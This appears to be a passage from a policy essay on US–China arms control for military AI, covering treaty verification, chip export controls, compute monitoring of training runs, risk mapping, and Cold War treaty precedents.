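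Dodge and Hochberg say American institutions would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party made sure its own people ignored it. They base this on China's conduct under trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong precedent for such cheating, but the INF Treaty is a more mixed one. The two sides destroyed their missiles under inspection, which removed a whole class of weapons for years. According to the United States, Russia later tested a new missile that broke the treaty. The United States detected the tests and withdrew in 2019, but catching Russia didn't bring it back into compliance. Dodge and Hochberg similarly point out that other governments knew about Germany's violations in the 1930s and didn't punish them.

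Whether limits favour the side that is behind depends on the limit. Dodge and Hochberg think China trails in foundation models and in the hardware that runs them, so a general slowdown that only the United States obeyed would clearly help China. But a treaty can also preserve a lead. The 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. Japan later resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. By contrast, a rule about how close a drone boat may come to a warship restricts the leader and the follower about equally.

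Dodge and Hochberg's most convincing point is that the same AI model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins within a single day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". A cap on models would therefore make little sense. They also say that computing time, talent and electricity can't be inspected or capped, but they want the United States to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking tools, which requires knowing where the chips go.

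They acknowledge that this works badly at present. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. A treaty would face the same smuggling, but it could oblige China to keep records and answer questions, which an embargo can't. An embargo might slow China's next generation of systems, but it wouldn't prevent a Chinese drone already at sea from misidentifying an American ship.

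### What could inspectors see?

Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways to check limits on AI. Each would detect something, though often not the thing that worries governments most.

| What the agreement covers | What a rival could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software, through inspections | A forbidden program on the day of the visit | An update after the inspectors leave |
| Size, range or payload | Weapons that exceed the limit | Whether any weapon uses AI |
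| Conduct | A boat that comes too close or a drone that fires | Software with no visible conduct, such as AI in a nuclear command post |
| Chips and data centres | A very large training run | Small models, copied models and how anyone uses them |

Software inspections could become somewhat less intrusive if, for example, inspectors took a digital fingerprint of a program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It would show that a drone was running the version its owner had declared, without revealing how the program worked. But it wouldn't show what that version does, and the owner could load a different one the next day. Scharre and Lamberth mention continuous monitoring, or building the permitted functions into hardware, as possible remedies. They consider inspections a weak solution until such methods exist.

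Limits on a weapon's physical features apply whatever software it runs. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those with a human pilot. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads. But such limits also take away weapons that states had no wish to ban, and few states are likely to accept that after seeing both armies in the Ukraine war rely heavily on cheap piloted drones.

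Rules of conduct, such as those setting distances and signals for uncrewed ships, are easier to check because the other navy is there to watch. They can't prevent the first violation, but the ship's owner can't benefit from it in secret for long.

Daley examines the fourth approach, monitoring computing power, in detail. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size in advance. It would work roughly as follows:

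1. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the owners of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can secretly alter.
2. A joint office would compare the records with lists of chips and with other evidence, such as power use.
3. If something didn't match, the office could ask for limited access to the site.
4. The two governments would have agreed beforehand which violations are serious and what follows from them.

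Such an agreement would only warn each side of what the other was about to train, which is a smaller concession than a cap. A large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it would be difficult to hide. But a company could split a run between several sites or find a method that needs less computation. If methods improved threefold each year, a model at the threshold today would need only a ninth as much computation in two years. A program that recognises ships is also far too small to reach the threshold, so the agreement would never have covered the software on the Spratly patrol boat. And if the office discovered a secret run only after the model was finished, the warning would come too late.

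Better monitoring doesn't necessarily make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that small satellites and AI can help states check each other's compliance, but the same information can serve other purposes. Daley describes a possible loop in which a government fears that a rival's AI will deduce military secrets from its computing records, so it hands over fewer of them. The rival becomes less certain that the government is complying and demands more access, which increases the government's fear of spying. Daley would slow this loop by designing systems to reveal only whether a computing run broke the rules, and by letting the inspected side check what else the systems might reveal. This approach is unproven against a hostile state.

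Engineers also can't decide for governments how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty agreed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, and left out underground tests.

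Another objection is that AI changes too fast for any treaty. Perry World House calls this overstated, because the speed at which armed forces absorb AI matters more than the speed at which companies improve it. In its view, an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that will stay in flux for years rather than months. Maven's history partly supports this reply. The project took almost nine years to go from its founding to a major war, but its users then doubled within about eight months, and the Pentagon now wants new models within 30 days of their release. A rule that officers must be able to see each warning sensor separately would still make sense after many changes of model, unlike a rule about one type of model, which could be out of date by the time diplomats signed it.

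### What a map can do for a treaty

Governments map risks to decide which to deal with first, whereas they negotiate arms limits to make rivals give something up.

| | Risk mapping | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Nothing by itself; it sorts and ranks hazards | The possession, deployment or use of weapons |
| Information needed | Plausible scenarios and some knowledge of how systems fail | Evidence of what a rival has or does |
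| Can others see cheating? | There is no promise to break, though a state can hide what it fears most | Often for missiles and ships, rarely for software |
| How it fails | It omits a hazard, ranks it badly, or nobody acts on it | A state cheats, withdraws or switches to something the text doesn't cover |

Risk mapping has an advantage over arms control where AI is hardest to control. Two delegations can discuss what happens when a ship-recognition program fails without showing each other the program, so low distinguishability, which ruins a treaty, hardly affects mapping. But mapping is less demanding because it doesn't commit states to limit their weapons. A state can rank drone swarms as a grave danger and order 10,000 drones the next day without breaking its word.

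Sisson argues that measures to govern military AI, from joint statements to binding agreements, will last only if both countries accept the method for choosing what to govern. She doesn't present her model as an alternative to agreements. Sun also wants to go further than mapping. He proposes that the major powers declare some military uses of AI off limits, so that these red lines work like taboos, and eventually write binding rules.

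Risk mapping can help negotiators prepare such rules by dividing a vague danger into specific ones. Since "no AI" can't work as a rule, they need a list of particular uses and agreed definitions. Kahl suggests, for instance, that the two countries define what counts as intentional or accidental disruption of a system. A treaty could later use the same definitions.

Negotiators could then ask whether a rival would be able to see each step in a scenario. In the Spratly case, no outsider could observe the software mislabelling the cutter, so a treaty on that step would not work and the navy would have to fix the software itself. But the cutter's crew can detect the boat's weapons radar and its approach, and the frigate's captain can later see it coming, so rules on those steps could work. The negotiators of 1963 divided nuclear tests in much the same way.

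The map also helps arms controllers avoid the easy mistake of limiting whatever is simplest to count. A limit on drone size might be easy to verify but still leave both countries with early-warning displays that combine all their sensor readings into one alarming number.

But a risk map can't replace an agreement when the danger comes from something a state wants to keep. China and the United States could both rank software that finds hidden missiles as a top risk and agree on exactly how it might lead to war. Neither would be any safer until one of them gave up the software or protected its missiles better. To manage such a risk, each side needs a promise from the other and some reason to believe it, which mapping doesn't provide.

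Technical work on verification can still advance before governments agree to be bound by a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and Daley notes that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted many of its ideas. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.
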